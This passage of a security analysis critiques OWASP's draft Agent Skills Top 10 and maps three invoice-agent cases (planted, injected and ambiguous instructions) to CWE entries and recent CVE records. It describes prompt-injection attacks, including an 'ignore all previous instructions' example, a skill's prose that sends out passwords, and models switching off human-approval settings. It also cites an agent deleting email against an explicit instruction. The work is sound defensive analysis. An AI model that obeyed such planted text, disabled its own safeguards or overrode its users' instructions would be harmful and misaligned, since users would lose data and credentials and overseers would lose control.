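OWASP's example under AST03 is weak support for its point about intent. In the example, a skill is allowed to run SELECT queries, which read from a database, but an injection gets it to run DELETE. A database login with read-only rights would block the DELETE regardless of intent. The point holds better where the same operation can be right or wrong. For example, deleting a temporary download and deleting an invoice from 2022 are the same operation to a file system, so a permission check on the operation alone can't distinguish them.

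### Threats, weaknesses and missing controls

The terms used earlier for the online shop divide the ten entries into three groups. Malicious skills and supply chain compromise (AST01 and AST02) are threats. AST03 to AST06 are weaknesses in the skill or the runtime that hosts it. AST07 to AST10 are missing controls or processes.

OWASP's severity ratings match these groups exactly, although OWASP doesn't use the groups itself. It rates the two threats critical, the four weaknesses high and the four missing controls medium. Version 0.5 doesn't explain its scoring method, and the ratings may well reflect an entry's type more than the harm it does. A security team working down the list would reach scanning eighth, even though OWASP recommends scanning as one of the main measures against malicious skills, the first entry.

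The grouping holds up only roughly against the text:

- AST05 and AST06 fit well, and AST09 is plainly a missing process.
- OWASP opens AST02 with the *absence* of provenance controls, meaning ways to check where a skill came from, and then describes attackers who exploit it. That is a missing control and a threat in one entry.
- AST04 is a weakness by definition (nobody validates the fields), but all four of its scenarios are attacks.
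- AST07 combines two opposite problems. One is that users don't install fixes, and the other is that they install harmful updates automatically.
- Cross-platform reuse is an ordinary activity and harmless in itself. What's missing is a check afterwards.

Some events appear under two entries. In both AST02 and AST07, an attacker takes over a trusted skill author's account and publishes a version with a backdoor, though in AST07 the agents also update themselves. The same incident can therefore be rated critical or medium, depending on which entry it is filed under. A skill that writes lasting instructions into the agent's identity file appears under both AST01 and AST03. One of the AST05 scenarios describes a skill that installs a malicious code library, which isn't deserialization.

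The cross-references are more helpful than the ranking. AST01 and AST02 each get references from all nine other entries, whereas AST05 and AST10 get only two each. The notes beside these references mostly describe causes. For instance, poor scanning lets malicious skills through, and excessive permissions make them more harmful. So the list is best understood as two kinds of event and eight conditions that make them more likely or worse. An analyst could record an incident under AST01 or AST02 and separately note which of the eight conditions contributed, though OWASP gives no such rule.

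### Errors in the mappings

OWASP maps each entry to other standards, including its own LLM list, MITRE's CWE, and the seven-layer threat model MAESTRO. The table compares the CWE titles OWASP gives with MITRE's official ones.

| Entry | LLM entry cited | CWE cited, with OWASP's title | Same as MITRE's title? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST01 | LLM03 Supply Chain; LLM01 Prompt Injection | None | |
| AST02 | LLM03 Supply Chain | CWE-494 Download of Code Without Integrity Check | Yes |
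| AST03 | LLM09 Misinformation / Excessive Agency | CWE-250 Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | Yes |
| AST04 | LLM04 Data/Model Poisoning | CWE-345 Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity | Yes |
| AST05 | None | CWE-502 Deserialization of Untrusted Data | Yes |
| AST06 | LLM08 Excessive Agency | CWE-653 Insufficient Compartmentalization | An older title |
| AST07 | LLM03 Supply Chain | CWE-1329 Reliance on Component Without Verification | **No** |
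| AST08 | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | CWE-693 Protection Mechanism Failure | Yes |
| AST09 | LLM09 Misinformation / Excessive Agency | None | |
| AST10 | LLM03 Supply Chain | CWE-1357 Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component | Yes |

CWE-1329, which MITRE titles "Reliance on Component That is Not Updateable", covers parts that nobody can update, such as code fixed permanently in a chip. AST07 instead covers skills that people can update but don't, or that update without a check. CWE-494, which OWASP cites under AST02, would fit the unchecked update better. The title for CWE-653 is a smaller issue, since MITRE has only reworded it to "Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization".

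The gap at AST01, the entry for harmful instructions in a skill's prose, is more serious. The entry has no CWE number, so an organisation that tracks its problems by CWE number has nowhere to record case A. OWASP may have had a reason for this, since a planted instruction is hardly a flaw in the usual sense, but it doesn't give one. None of the ten entries cites CWE-1427 either, which MITRE created for prompts that a program builds from untrusted input. AST09 also lacks a number, which makes sense because a missing inventory isn't a flaw in a product.

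The LLM numbers are unreliable too. Excessive Agency is listed as LLM09 under AST03 and AST09 but as LLM08 under AST06. LLM08 was its number in 2023. LLM09 was never correct, and in 2025 it meant Misinformation. Supply Chain was correctly LLM03 when version 0.5 came out, but LLM03 is Excessive Agency in the current edition, so these numbers should be given with a year.

Some pairings also match poorly in content. AST04, which covers misleading names or descriptions on skills, is paired with Data and Model Poisoning, which is mainly about the data that shapes a model. None of the ten entries maps to the ASI list, although ASI04, which covers third-party prompts that an agent loads at runtime, is very close to AST01.

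### Which files the platforms read

OWASP lists skill formats by platform: SKILL.md for OpenClaw, skill.json or YAML for Claude Code, manifest.json for Cursor and Codex (two other coding agents), and package.json for the code editor VS Code. The vendors' documentation doesn't support most of this. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a skill in Claude Code as a folder with a SKILL.md and mentions no skill.json. Cursor also loads skills from folders that contain a SKILL.md, including those in the Claude and Codex directories. VS Code's conventional extensions do have a package.json, but the Agent Skills quickstart has the reader create a SKILL.md skill and run it in VS Code.

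Anthropic published a shared skill format in December 2025, before OWASP wrote that none existed. This undermines the premise of AST10, the entry on cross-platform reuse. OWASP's own evidence also suggests that skills share a format, since it includes a malicious SKILL.md that works unchanged on two runtimes.

The risk remains because platforms add their own fields to the shared format. In Claude Code, for example, an author can list tools under disallowed-tools to make them unavailable while the skill is active. Other platforms ignore such fields without warning, according to *Frontmatter Compatibility*, martinp7r's documentation for a small skills tool. An author who relied on disallowed-tools would lose that protection there. Anthropic's upload check for claude.ai rejects skills with unknown fields, which is less convenient, but the author learns that something is wrong.

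The web version of OWASP's *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse* includes a small tool for comparing a skill's settings before and after a move between platforms. Readers paste in both versions, and the tool highlights security properties that were lost or weakened, such as a list of permitted domains that became general network access.

### The Universal Skill Format

OWASP's main answer to the problem is a proposed standard for the labelled fields at the top of a skill. It is meant to reduce the other nine risks as well. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* sets out these fields:

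| Field | What the author fills in | What a program could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| name, version, description | The skill's name, release number and purpose | Check the form, but not whether the description is honest |
| platforms | The agents the skill is for | Refuse to load it elsewhere |
| author | A name, an identity tied to a web domain, a public key | Check that the domain's owner has published that key |
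| permissions: files | Files the skill may read, may write and must not write | Block access to all others |
| permissions: network | Domains the skill may contact | Block all others |
| permissions: shell | Whether the skill may run commands | Block commands |
| permissions: tools | Tools the skill may use | Withhold the rest |
| requires | Other programs needed, and the oldest runtime that works | Check before loading |
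| risk_tier | A grade from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive) | Compare it with the permissions |
| scan_status | Which scanner ran, when, and the result | Little, unless it runs the scan again |
| signature, content_hash | A digital signature, and a fingerprint of the whole package | Detect later changes |
| changelog | Notes on each release | Nothing |

The four permissions are the only part that a runtime could enforce. If the network field lists one domain, a sandbox can refuse every other connection, whatever the model has read and however it understood it. The description and the risk tier are the skill author's own assessment, which a program can display or use to sort skills.

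Under AST04, OWASP warns that an attacker can grade a destructive skill as L0, yet it also presents the risk tier as a way to approve skills automatically "without per-skill review". It recommends comparing the tier with the declared permissions and testing those permissions in a sandbox before publication. The tier is a reasonable aid for sorting skills if these checks are made, but without them an organisation that approves every L0 skill would be relying on the skill author's word. The same problem applies to scan_status, since a malicious author can simply type "pass".

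For the invoice skill, the enforceable part might look like this:

```
permissions:
  files:
    read: [invoices/, ledger.csv]
    write: [invoices/, ledger.csv]
    deny_write: [SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, AGENTS.md]
  network:
    allow: [mail.example.com]
    deny: "*"
  shell: true
  tools: [read_mail, read_file, write_file]
risk_tier: L1
```

Some agents keep their identity, memory and standing rules in the three files under deny_write. Protecting these files by default is a good idea, because a harmful sentence there would remain after the skill that wrote it was removed.

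Filling in the form also reveals some problems. The skill has to run a Python script, so shell must be true, which allows every other command too. OWASP criticises on-off switches for network access but has kept one for commands. The existing allowed-tools field is more precise, since it can allow only Python. OWASP also wants explicit paths without wildcards, but the skill creates files named after suppliers, and nobody can list those names in advance. The specification is unclear on whether a folder counts as a path. The form has permissions for reading and writing but none for deleting.

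OWASP phrases all its rules for a valid form with "should", which in technical standards marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and it expects a signature only on skills for "production distribution". The fingerprint is supposed to cover the whole package, but it can't cover the field that contains it. To compute the same fingerprint, two programs need a common rule about what to leave out, and the specification doesn't provide one.

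Adoption would also be difficult. Of the six fields in the official Agent Skills format, only the name and the description are among OWASP's twelve, so OWASP's format is not a superset of all current formats, as OWASP claims. Anthropic's upload check would reject the other ten OWASP fields. An author could put them in the official metadata field, which is meant for extra information, but that field takes only simple text values. Anthropic also states that Claude Code doesn't act on the field's contents, so nothing would enforce the permissions listed there.

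OWASP doesn't follow its own format elsewhere in the project. *Skill Development Best Practices* writes permissions in a different notation, and for Claude Code it recommends a JSON file with the setting "sandbox": true. Anthropic's documentation describes no such file, so a developer who copied the example might think a sandbox is in place when it isn't. In version 0.5, OWASP's example of a secure backup skill has general network access, against the advice in AST03. The skill's instructions include the sentence "Never executes arbitrary commands or accesses sensitive data," which doesn't restrict what the skill can do, and OWASP warns against trusting prose in the same document.

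### Declared and enforced permissions in practice

In Claude Code, people can easily mistake one for the other. Anthropic explains that the allowed-tools line in the invoice skill lets the agent read, write and use Python *without asking the user*. The line looks as if it limits the agent to those tools, but every other tool remains available under the user's normal settings. If a skill comes with a project, the line takes effect once the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. Anthropic advises people to review such skills before accepting because "a skill can grant itself broad tool access".

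The disallowed-tools field does restrict the agent, but only until the user sends the next message. The skill's text stays in the conversation after that. For example, a skill for filing invoices might ban sending mail. If the user's next message asks the agent to answer some emails, the invoice instructions would still be in the context, but the ban would be gone. For a lasting ban, users have to set a rule in their own permission settings.

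Per-skill permissions also pose a problem that conventional programs mostly don't have. An operating system can identify which program is trying to open a file, but an agent may have three skills in its context, and nothing in its request for a tool identifies the sentence that led to it. The runtime therefore has to choose which skill's permissions to apply. Claude Code can avoid this by running a skill in a subagent, a separate agent that starts without the earlier conversation and can have its own set of tools. The runtime can then apply that skill's permissions to the subagent.

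Scripts need their own limits, because if a runtime only filters its file-reading tool, add_to_ledger.py can still open any file the user can open. OWASP is right to ask for enforcement at runtime under AST03 and for containers under AST06. Containers are closed-off environments that apply the limits to everything inside them.

### The three invoice cases

| Case | Closest AST entry | What enforced permissions would change |
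|---|---|---|
| A: planted instruction | AST01 | They block the theft, unless the author has declared the thief's address |
| B: injected instruction | AST03, plus Prompt Injection from the LLM list | They block the forwarding if the skill has no tool for sending mail |
| C: ambiguous instruction | AST03, loosely | Very little |

Case A falls under AST01, because OWASP's definition expressly includes harmful instructions in the prose of a SKILL.md. If the author adds the sentence about passwords in an update, AST07 applies as well. The Universal Skill Format is of limited help here because the attacker fills in the permissions. But if the permissions were enforced, the attacker would have to name the receiving domain in a field that a reviewer or a program can check. Checking that field is much easier than finding one bad sentence in several pages of instructions.

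In case B, nothing is wrong with the skill's text, and the AST10 has no entry for injection through a document. But OWASP's definition of AST03 mentions a legitimate skill that an attacker misuses through prompt injection because its access is too broad, and that fits the invoice agent. The list of tools would help if reading and sending mail are separate tools, but the list of permitted domains wouldn't, because the agent does both through the same server. In Claude Code, the skill's author can do something similar to the list of tools with `disallowed-tools`, one of the few protections against case B that an author can add without the user's help. However, the author has to know what the mail tool is called on the user's machine.

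The overview page describes case B better than any of the ten entries. There OWASP borrows the "lethal trifecta" from Willison and the security company Palo Alto Networks, under which a skill is especially dangerous if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The invoice agent has access to the user's mailbox, reads documents from strangers and can send mail. Each of these is normal for an office assistant, but the combination is dangerous, and removing any one of them would prevent this theft. The trifecta would have been quite a useful category, since it applies to non-malicious skills and leads directly to a remedy.

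No entry in OWASP's list clearly covers case C. The closest match is an incident that OWASP cites under both AST03 and AST09. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta AI, asked an OpenClaw agent to review an inbox without taking any action, and it deleted large amounts of email before anyone stopped it. As in case C, there was no attacker. But Yue's agent went against a clear instruction, whereas the invoice agent followed the instructions in its file in a way the author hadn't intended.

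Over-privilege also doesn't fit the invoice case well. The skill needs to write to the invoice folder, and if there is no separate permission for deletion, it has only the access its job requires. Excessive Agency on the LLM list also covers badly written prompts, but in AST03 OWASP kept only the part about permissions. The overview page gives skill developers six rules, on least privilege, safe parsing, signing, fixed dependencies, honest metadata and the protection of identity files. None of them covers how to write instructions that an agent can't easily misread.

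## Which entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration fits a harmful instruction?

OWASP cites no number from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for AST01, its entry for malicious skills. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* contains 956 weaknesses, so a suitable one may exist. MITRE has also added three entries about generative AI since 2024. MITRE's definition of a weakness and its guidance on using the numbers help determine which entries fit.

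### How the catalogue works

MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes a March 2006 forerunner of CWE that sorted more than 1,500 recorded vulnerabilities into about 290 types. At the time, the same flaw often had several names, and some of them described the attack or the damage instead of the condition that made the attack possible. CWE names these conditions, while a separate catalogue, CAPEC, covers the methods attackers use.

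CWE groups weaknesses into four levels, from abstract to specific. MITRE assigns an entry to a level by how many "dimensions" the entry specifies, such as the behaviour, the affected resource, the technology or the programming language.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | One or two dimensions, usually with no particular technology | CWE-77, command injection |
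| Base | Two or three dimensions, enough to suggest how to find and prevent the flaw | CWE-78, injection into operating system commands |
| Variant | Three to five dimensions, usually tied to one language or technology | CWE-95, injection into a function that runs text as code |

Neutralization means making outside data harmless before another component interprets it. All four examples belong to that family.

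The catalogue also has views, which select entries for a particular audience or purpose, and groupings, which collect related entries within a view. Both have CWE numbers, but MITRE prohibits using them to label a vulnerability because a collection can't be the cause of a flaw.

Mapping means assigning a CWE number to a particular vulnerability, and the result normally goes into the CVE record. Each CWE entry has a mapping label, such as "allowed" or "discouraged", and MITRE prefers base-level entries. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) summarises a podcast in which CWE staff discuss common mapping mistakes, especially choosing overly broad or discouraged entries. They advise looking for the underlying weakness and not just the impact.

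### CWE-1427: prompts built from outside text

CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, is the closest thing in the catalogue to an entry for prompt injection. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and it appeared that November. As MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines it, a product has this weakness if three things are true:

- The product builds prompts for a language model.
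- It uses data from outside to build them.
- The way it builds them leaves the model unable to tell the user's input from the developer's instructions.

MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term but notes that the term names an attack, which may succeed through this weakness or others. So a mention of prompt injection in an incident report isn't enough to determine which CWE number applies.

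MITRE classifies CWE-1427 as a base weakness under CWE-77, command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside text without making the text safe. MITRE therefore treats a prompt as a command to the model.

The main example is a small program that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user types two CWE numbers, and the program pastes them into a prompt asking a chatbot to compare them. An attacker types a number followed by a request to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem about a parrot. The chatbot compares the entries and then adds the poem. MITRE's fix is to accept only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits.

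This works well because valid input has a fixed format. The invoice agent's developer could apply a similar check to a date or an amount, but the agent has to read the whole invoice to find those values. No simple pattern matches every legitimate invoice while excluding every harmful sentence.

In another example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE's corrected version adds instructions to refuse, and MITRE considers the risk "significantly mitigated". It then recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt, as OWASP does. This is the better fix because the model may not follow the added instructions. MITRE edited the examples again for version 5.0 of the catalogue.

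MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective, and separating instructions from input more clearly within the prompt as moderately effective. The "high" rating seems optimistic, because MITRE acknowledges in the same entry that attackers can use plain language and that the model often can't recognise which instructions are malicious. A filter for dangerous characters would miss a malicious instruction written in plain language. The advice on testing is more useful for agents. MITRE recommends running the same test several times, because a model may respond differently each time, and testing again whenever the model changes.

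For skills, the most important part of the entry is its comment on mapping. MITRE asks analysts to check that the flaw arises when the product generates the prompt. A different CWE might be needed if the core problem is jailbreaking (getting a model to abandon its safety rules), an accidental leak of sensitive information, or a prompt from a third-party source that the product should not have trusted. MITRE doesn't say which CWE to use instead. It adds that the last situation "may occur with indirect prompt injection", meaning injection through a document or web page, so the entry may not fit even case B, the injected instruction.

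### Unchecked output and badly chosen settings

CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, applies when a product uses a generative model whose output it can't directly control, but doesn't adequately check that the output complies with the product's security, content or privacy policy. In an agent, that output includes requests to use tools. A runtime that carried out every command the model wrote, without any check, would be a clear example.

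In *CWE-1426*, MITRE discourages using that entry to label vulnerabilities, although it is a base-level entry. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists three CVE records that use it anyway. One of them, CVE-2025-62453, is a flaw in GitHub Copilot and VS Code that lets an attacker bypass a security feature.

Another, CVE-2025-31363, concerns the workplace chat program Mattermost. According to GCVE, Mattermost didn't restrict the domains the model could request to contact. An attacker could use prompt injection in the AI plugin's Jira tool to extract data from servers the victim could reach. CWE-1427 would describe how the attacker got in. But the missing safeguard was a check on the addresses in the model's requests, so the discouraged entry better describes what a developer needs to repair.

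CWE-1434, which MITRE added in September 2025, covers only numerical configuration settings. CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1434* (2025), a copy of the entry on a vulnerability website, lists temperature, Top P and Top K, which control how randomly the model picks its next word. A product has the weakness if the chosen values produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs.

MITRE's *CWE-1434* allows vulnerabilities to be mapped to this entry, though reports may rarely use it. CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail* (2025) explains that people who report vulnerabilities may focus on the damage, and that outside researchers may be unable to see the settings. In the invoice agent, a high temperature might make the model misread the spending limit in step 4 more often. Lowering the temperature wouldn't make a planted sentence harmless, and might even make the model follow that sentence more consistently.

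### The view for AI products

In April 2026, with version 4.20, MITRE added a view called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448), which contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue. Four are specific to AI: CWE-1426, CWE-1427, CWE-1434 and the older CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that misidentify an image or sound after someone has altered it.

The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses:

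- Seven concern text that another component goes on to interpret. They are command injection (CWE-77 and CWE-78), code injection (CWE-94 and CWE-95), cross-site scripting (CWE-79), injection into templates (CWE-1336) and faulty encoding of output (CWE-116).
- Three concern files and data: access to files outside the intended folder (CWE-22), uploads of dangerous files (CWE-434) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502).
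- Three concern access and requests: unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), missing authorization (CWE-862) and server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address it shouldn't.

MITRE notes that many reported AI vulnerabilities stem from such common weaknesses, which would explain the proportion. Oddly, the grouping of general weaknesses repeats CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434, although it is meant for weaknesses that often appear in products without AI.

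The view has no entry for malicious or untrusted components. An analyst who checks only this view for case A, the planted instruction, will find CWE-1427 and may choose it, even though the rest of the catalogue has entries that fit better.

MITRE lists "Excessive Agency", one of OWASP's risks, as an alternate term for CWE-250 (Execution with Unnecessary Privileges). Similarly, rharang, the former contributor to OWASP's list, proposed renaming the risk after least privilege. Treating the risk as a privilege problem gives developers a familiar remedy but loses part of OWASP's meaning. Of OWASP's three root causes, CWE-250 covers excessive permissions well and can probably include excessive functionality. It fits excessive autonomy less well, because an agent that deletes a file without asking may have exactly the permissions it needs.

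### What version 5.0 changed

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026. Most of the changes are to the format. Programs that read the older format can use version 4.21, released the same day with parallel content.

MITRE can now use AI-specific development phases to describe where a weakness arises, how to detect it and how to prevent it. Previously it had only conventional phases such as design, implementation and system configuration. Writing a skill doesn't fit easily into any of those, because the author may never have built software and may think of the file as notes for a colleague. MITRE hasn't yet applied the new phases to CWE-1427, where version 5.0 changed only the examples.

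A new relation called "Overlaps" links entries that cover some of the same flaws, which MITRE expects to be uncommon. Unlike the parent-child relation, it works in both directions. It could eventually help classify prompt flaws, which often seem to fit two entries, but CWE-1427 has no "Overlaps" link so far.

MITRE also renamed categories "groupings" because people confused them with classes. It removed the popular short names from many titles, so the title of CWE-77, for example, no longer ends with "('Command Injection')". Removing these names makes sense for a catalogue of weaknesses, since many of them refer to attacks.

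Version 5.0 also added 16 weaknesses, but probably none is specific to prompts or agents. Such a weakness would almost certainly belong in the AI-specific grouping, most likely under CWE-1427, CWE-1426 or CWE-77, and MITRE's comparison of the two versions shows no new relations for any of these. The grouping of general weaknesses in AI products did change, so one of the 16 may affect agents as any ordinary flaw would. CWE-1461, a new weakness that MITRE describes in its announcement, is about hardware design. The three new views cover the programming languages Python and Go, and industrial controllers.

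Further entries may come from the AI working group, which finds and fixes gaps in the coverage of AI, according to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*. In September 2026, MITRE started a cross-domain group that will work on how people define and map weaknesses in software, hardware and AI.

### The invoice cases

A CWE entry describes a flaw in "the product". The invoice agent involves at least two products, the skill and the runtime that loads it, so the right CWE entry depends on which one the analyst is describing.

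| Case | Entry | Product with the flaw | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted instruction | CWE-506 Embedded Malicious Code | The skill | Good, if prose counts as code |
| A | CWE-829 Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere | The agent that loads the skill | Good, but describes exposure and not the harm |
| A | CWE-1357 Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component | The agent that loads the skill | Correct but vague |
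| A | CWE-1427 | The runtime | Poor |
| B: injected instruction | CWE-1427 | The runtime | Good, despite MITRE's comment |
| C: ambiguous instruction | CWE-1426 | The runtime | Partial, and MITRE discourages the label |
| C | CWE-250 | The runtime or its set-up | Weak |
| C | CWE-356 Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action | The runtime | Good for the missing control |

**Case A.** CWE-506 (Embedded Malicious Code) is the most natural label for the skill itself. It already has more specific related entries for spyware and for logic bombs, which are pieces of code that do damage when some condition is met. The planted sentence works like spyware because it tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outsider. "Code" usually means a program, and SKILL.md is mostly English, but the agent acts on the sentence as it would on a script. CWE-506 would clearly apply if the author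 had put the same theft into add_to_ledger.py, and moving it to another file in the folder shouldn't change the category.

CWE-829 describes a weakness on the user's side, in a product that takes in executable functionality, such as a code library, from a source outside its intended control. An agent that loads a stranger's skill fits this description if prose counts as functionality. The weakness exists as soon as the skill is installed, whether or not the skill is malicious. CWE-829 can therefore help users decide how to install skills, but it can't distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones.

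CWE-1357 is more abstract and could cover a malicious skill, an abandoned one, or one from an author nobody can identify. An analyst could use it when they know nothing more, but it gives little guidance on the remedy.

CWE-1427 doesn't fit, although it's the entry people are most likely to look up. The weakness requires confusion between outside input and the developer's directives. In case A, the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it, and the runtime correctly passed its text to the model as instructions. Even if the runtime separated instructions from data perfectly, the planted sentence would still be an instruction. MITRE's mapping comment also excludes prompts from third parties that the product should not have trusted, such as this skill's author.

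The definition of CWE-1427 fits **Case B** almost word for word. The runtime builds a prompt that includes the invoice, and the model can't reliably tell the supplier's text from the instructions it should follow. The definition covers any "externally-provided data", which includes a supplier's invoice, although it later refers to "user-supplied inputs". In its longer description, MITRE also warns about outside sources that may contain untrusted data.

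The comment about indirect injection probably means that the right entry depends on the role the source was meant to have. The agent has to read invoices from strangers, but nobody intended those invoices to give it orders. The runtime failed to treat the invoice only as material to work on, which is the mistake CWE-1427 describes. A different entry would fit if the developer had told the agent to fetch its instructions from a web page that anyone could edit.

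The CWE number applies to the runtime or to an application built on it, not to the skill, because the skill's author didn't write the program that assembles the prompt.

A single CWE entry also doesn't explain the whole loss, since an agent without permission to send mail could not have forwarded the mailbox. MITRE uses the term *composite* for a set of weaknesses that must all be present at once for a vulnerability to exist. Case B could be described as a composite of CWE-1427 and CWE-250, which is more informative than either label alone because it shows that removing either weakness would be enough to prevent the loss.

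In Case C, the agent deleted four-year-old invoices because the skill told it to tidy up "old files". CWE-1426 formally fits, because the runtime carried out the model's deletion request without checking it against the intended policy. But no file said that invoices should be kept, so a validator could only have applied a general rule, such as a ban on deleting files older than the current task.

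CWE-250 fits if the agent had more access than it needed. But step 6 requires some deletion, so the privilege wasn't clearly unnecessary. Restricting deletion to a folder of temporary downloads would help, and an analyst could classify the lack of this restriction as CWE-250, though that would be easier to judge after the loss than before it.

CWE-356 is a better candidate, though it isn't in the view for AI products. Version 5.0 gave it the title Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action, which describes what the agent did when it deleted business records without asking. The entry also covers excessive autonomy, a part of Excessive Agency that CWE-250 doesn't cover.

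All three entries place the flaw in the runtime that acted on the ambiguous sentence, not in the sentence itself. This is reasonable if prose will always be somewhat ambiguous, but it leaves no CWE number for a skill author's habit of writing vague phrases such as "old files".

### How people use the numbers in practice

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVE records under CWE-1427 by mid-October 2026. The records vary widely in content, as four of them show.

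| Record | Product | What an attacker could do | Other entries that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-96893 | GitLab, a platform for software projects | Insert content into an AI agent's instructions, so that commands might run under other users' names | None needed |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's ready-made tools for agents | Run Python code without the human approval that the tool normally requires | CWE-862 |
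| CVE-2026-77931 | MoviePilot, an open-source media program | Place instructions in a web page or torrent description and so run commands on the computer | CWE-78, CWE-250 |
| CVE-2026-75130 | Context7, which supplies coding agents with documentation | Poison custom instructions so that agents leak credentials and delete files | CWE-829 |

The GitLab record is a clear example of CWE-1427. A logged-in user's text got into an agent's instructions. GitLab, whose employee found the flaw, attributes it to how its product built the conversation context.

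In the Amazon record, the label is much less helpful. The Python tool asks a person for consent before it runs code, but a crafted prompt could make the model pass the tool a setting that turned off this request. Separating text in the prompt more clearly would make the attack harder, but the more basic error is that the model could switch off a safeguard meant to control it. CWE-862, Missing Authorization, more closely describes this error, which a developer can fix in ordinary code.

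MoviePilot had the same problem. Its command tool had a confirmation setting for dangerous commands, but the model could set it to "true" on its own. The agent also had administrator rights. This is case B with a worse outcome, and again the attacker's text could reach the safeguard. The Coda skill described earlier failed in a similar way without any attacker.

The Context7 record is the most interesting one for skills. The harmful text was in Context7's custom instructions feature, which sent instructions to coding agents through an MCP server. It took effect when an agent made a routine request for documentation. For the user, this closely resembles case A because the text came through a channel meant for instructions. The record still uses CWE-1427, and its description attributes the flaw to Context7 passing on "unsanitized content". That makes sense if Context7 is the flawed product.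 For the agent that accepted the instructions, CWE-829 would fit at least as well, and MITRE's comment about untrusted third parties seems to favour it.

The organisations that issued the records rated GitLab's flaw 7.3 out of 10, Amazon's 8.1 and MoviePilot's 8.8 on version 3.1 of the standard severity scale. But CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of the GitLab, Amazon or Context7 flaws when it assessed them.

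The number of records classified under CWE-1427 is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, because there are only 19 and their flaws differ so much. The count excludes cases like Mattermost's, which was classified under CWE-1426, and includes cases where the main fault was in a permission check.

### Why a malicious skill often gets no CVE number

These records show that an AI flaw can get a CVE number the same way as any other flaw. Each names a product, the affected versions and a way an attacker can exploit it. GitLab and Amazon could also tell their users which version to install instead.

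The skill in case A doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody has exploited a flaw in it. There is no patch to wait for, so the remedy is to delete the skill and change the stolen passwords. Security people would usually call it malware, and a marketplace would remove it without a vulnerability report.

There are also practical obstacles to assigning a CVE number. The official Agent Skills format has no version field of its own, so it may be hard to state which copies are affected. An authorised organisation also has to issue the number. GitLab and Amazon did this for their own products, but a criminal who publishes skills won't. An outside organisation can issue it instead, as the security company VulnCheck did for MoviePilot and Context7, but it has to decide whether a skill with a few dozen users is worth a record.

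A CVE number is appropriate, however, when somebody sabotages a trusted product, because users need to know which releases are compromised and which older ones are safe. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used by many Linux systems, and Red Hat issued CVE-2024-3094 for it with the label CWE-506. A CVE number would be just as appropriate if an attacker took over a well-known skill author's account and added the sentence about passwords in an update.

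In case B, the runtime or the application could get a CVE number if its maker accepts that a flaw in the product let the injection through. The honest invoice skill probably wouldn't get one. Case C is the least likely to lead to one because no attacker exploits anything, but the runtime could get one for the same missing confirmation if somebody showed that an attacker could exploit it.

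## Is a harmful instruction an old kind of flaw or a new one?

Several CWE entries fit a harmful instruction only if prose counts as code. Some security specialists see little problem with that, because outside text has been changing what programs do for decades. Others think language models break an assumption behind the older categories. The disagreement matters in practice because developers who put a harmful instruction in a familiar category may rely on that category's usual fixes where they don't work.

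### The case for an old flaw

The argument that a harmful instruction is an old kind of flaw starts from the view that an AI system is software like any other. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that "AI is a type of software system". They concluded that its makers have the same duties as other manufacturers, such as shipping products that are secure without much configuration. The invoice agent's runtime, for example, would require confirmation before deleting files unless the user turned that setting off. This is good advice, but it concerns who is responsible for security, and makers would have the same duties even if prompt injection were an entirely new flaw.

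MITRE cites Lai and Spring in its view of weaknesses in AI products. AI researchers often explain prompt injection as a confusion between control (whatever determines what a program does) and data (the material it works on). MITRE also suggests, in a note on research gaps, that this distinction may matter less than the AI community thinks. CWE mostly defines weaknesses by insecure behaviour, which can come from design, code, configuration or, as in a trained model, data. By this standard, an agent that sends passwords to a stranger behaves insecurely whether the cause is a line of Python, a settings field or an English sentence.

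MITRE offers this as a working position. In the same note, it acknowledges that common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, and that research on those weaknesses is at an early stage.

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, compared OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications with CWE and found counterparts for all except Misinformation. For prompt injection they listed five: command injection (CWE-77), cross-site scripting (CWE-79), SQL injection (CWE-89), code injection (CWE-94) and CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompts built from outside text.

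A harmful instruction does resemble older flaws, but the use of five labels for one risk suggests that the resemblance is loose. The established fixes for the four older weaknesses rely on the fixed grammar of a programming language or a web page, which an invoice in plain English lacks. Singh and colleagues themselves list harmful natural-language instructions among three unresolved challenges.

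### Why SQL injection has a cure

In the online shop described earlier, a customer could type pieces of SQL into the search box and change the database command. A parameterised query prevents this in four steps:

1. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the products whose name equals ___".
2. The database parses the command and settles its structure: one search, in one table, with one comparison.
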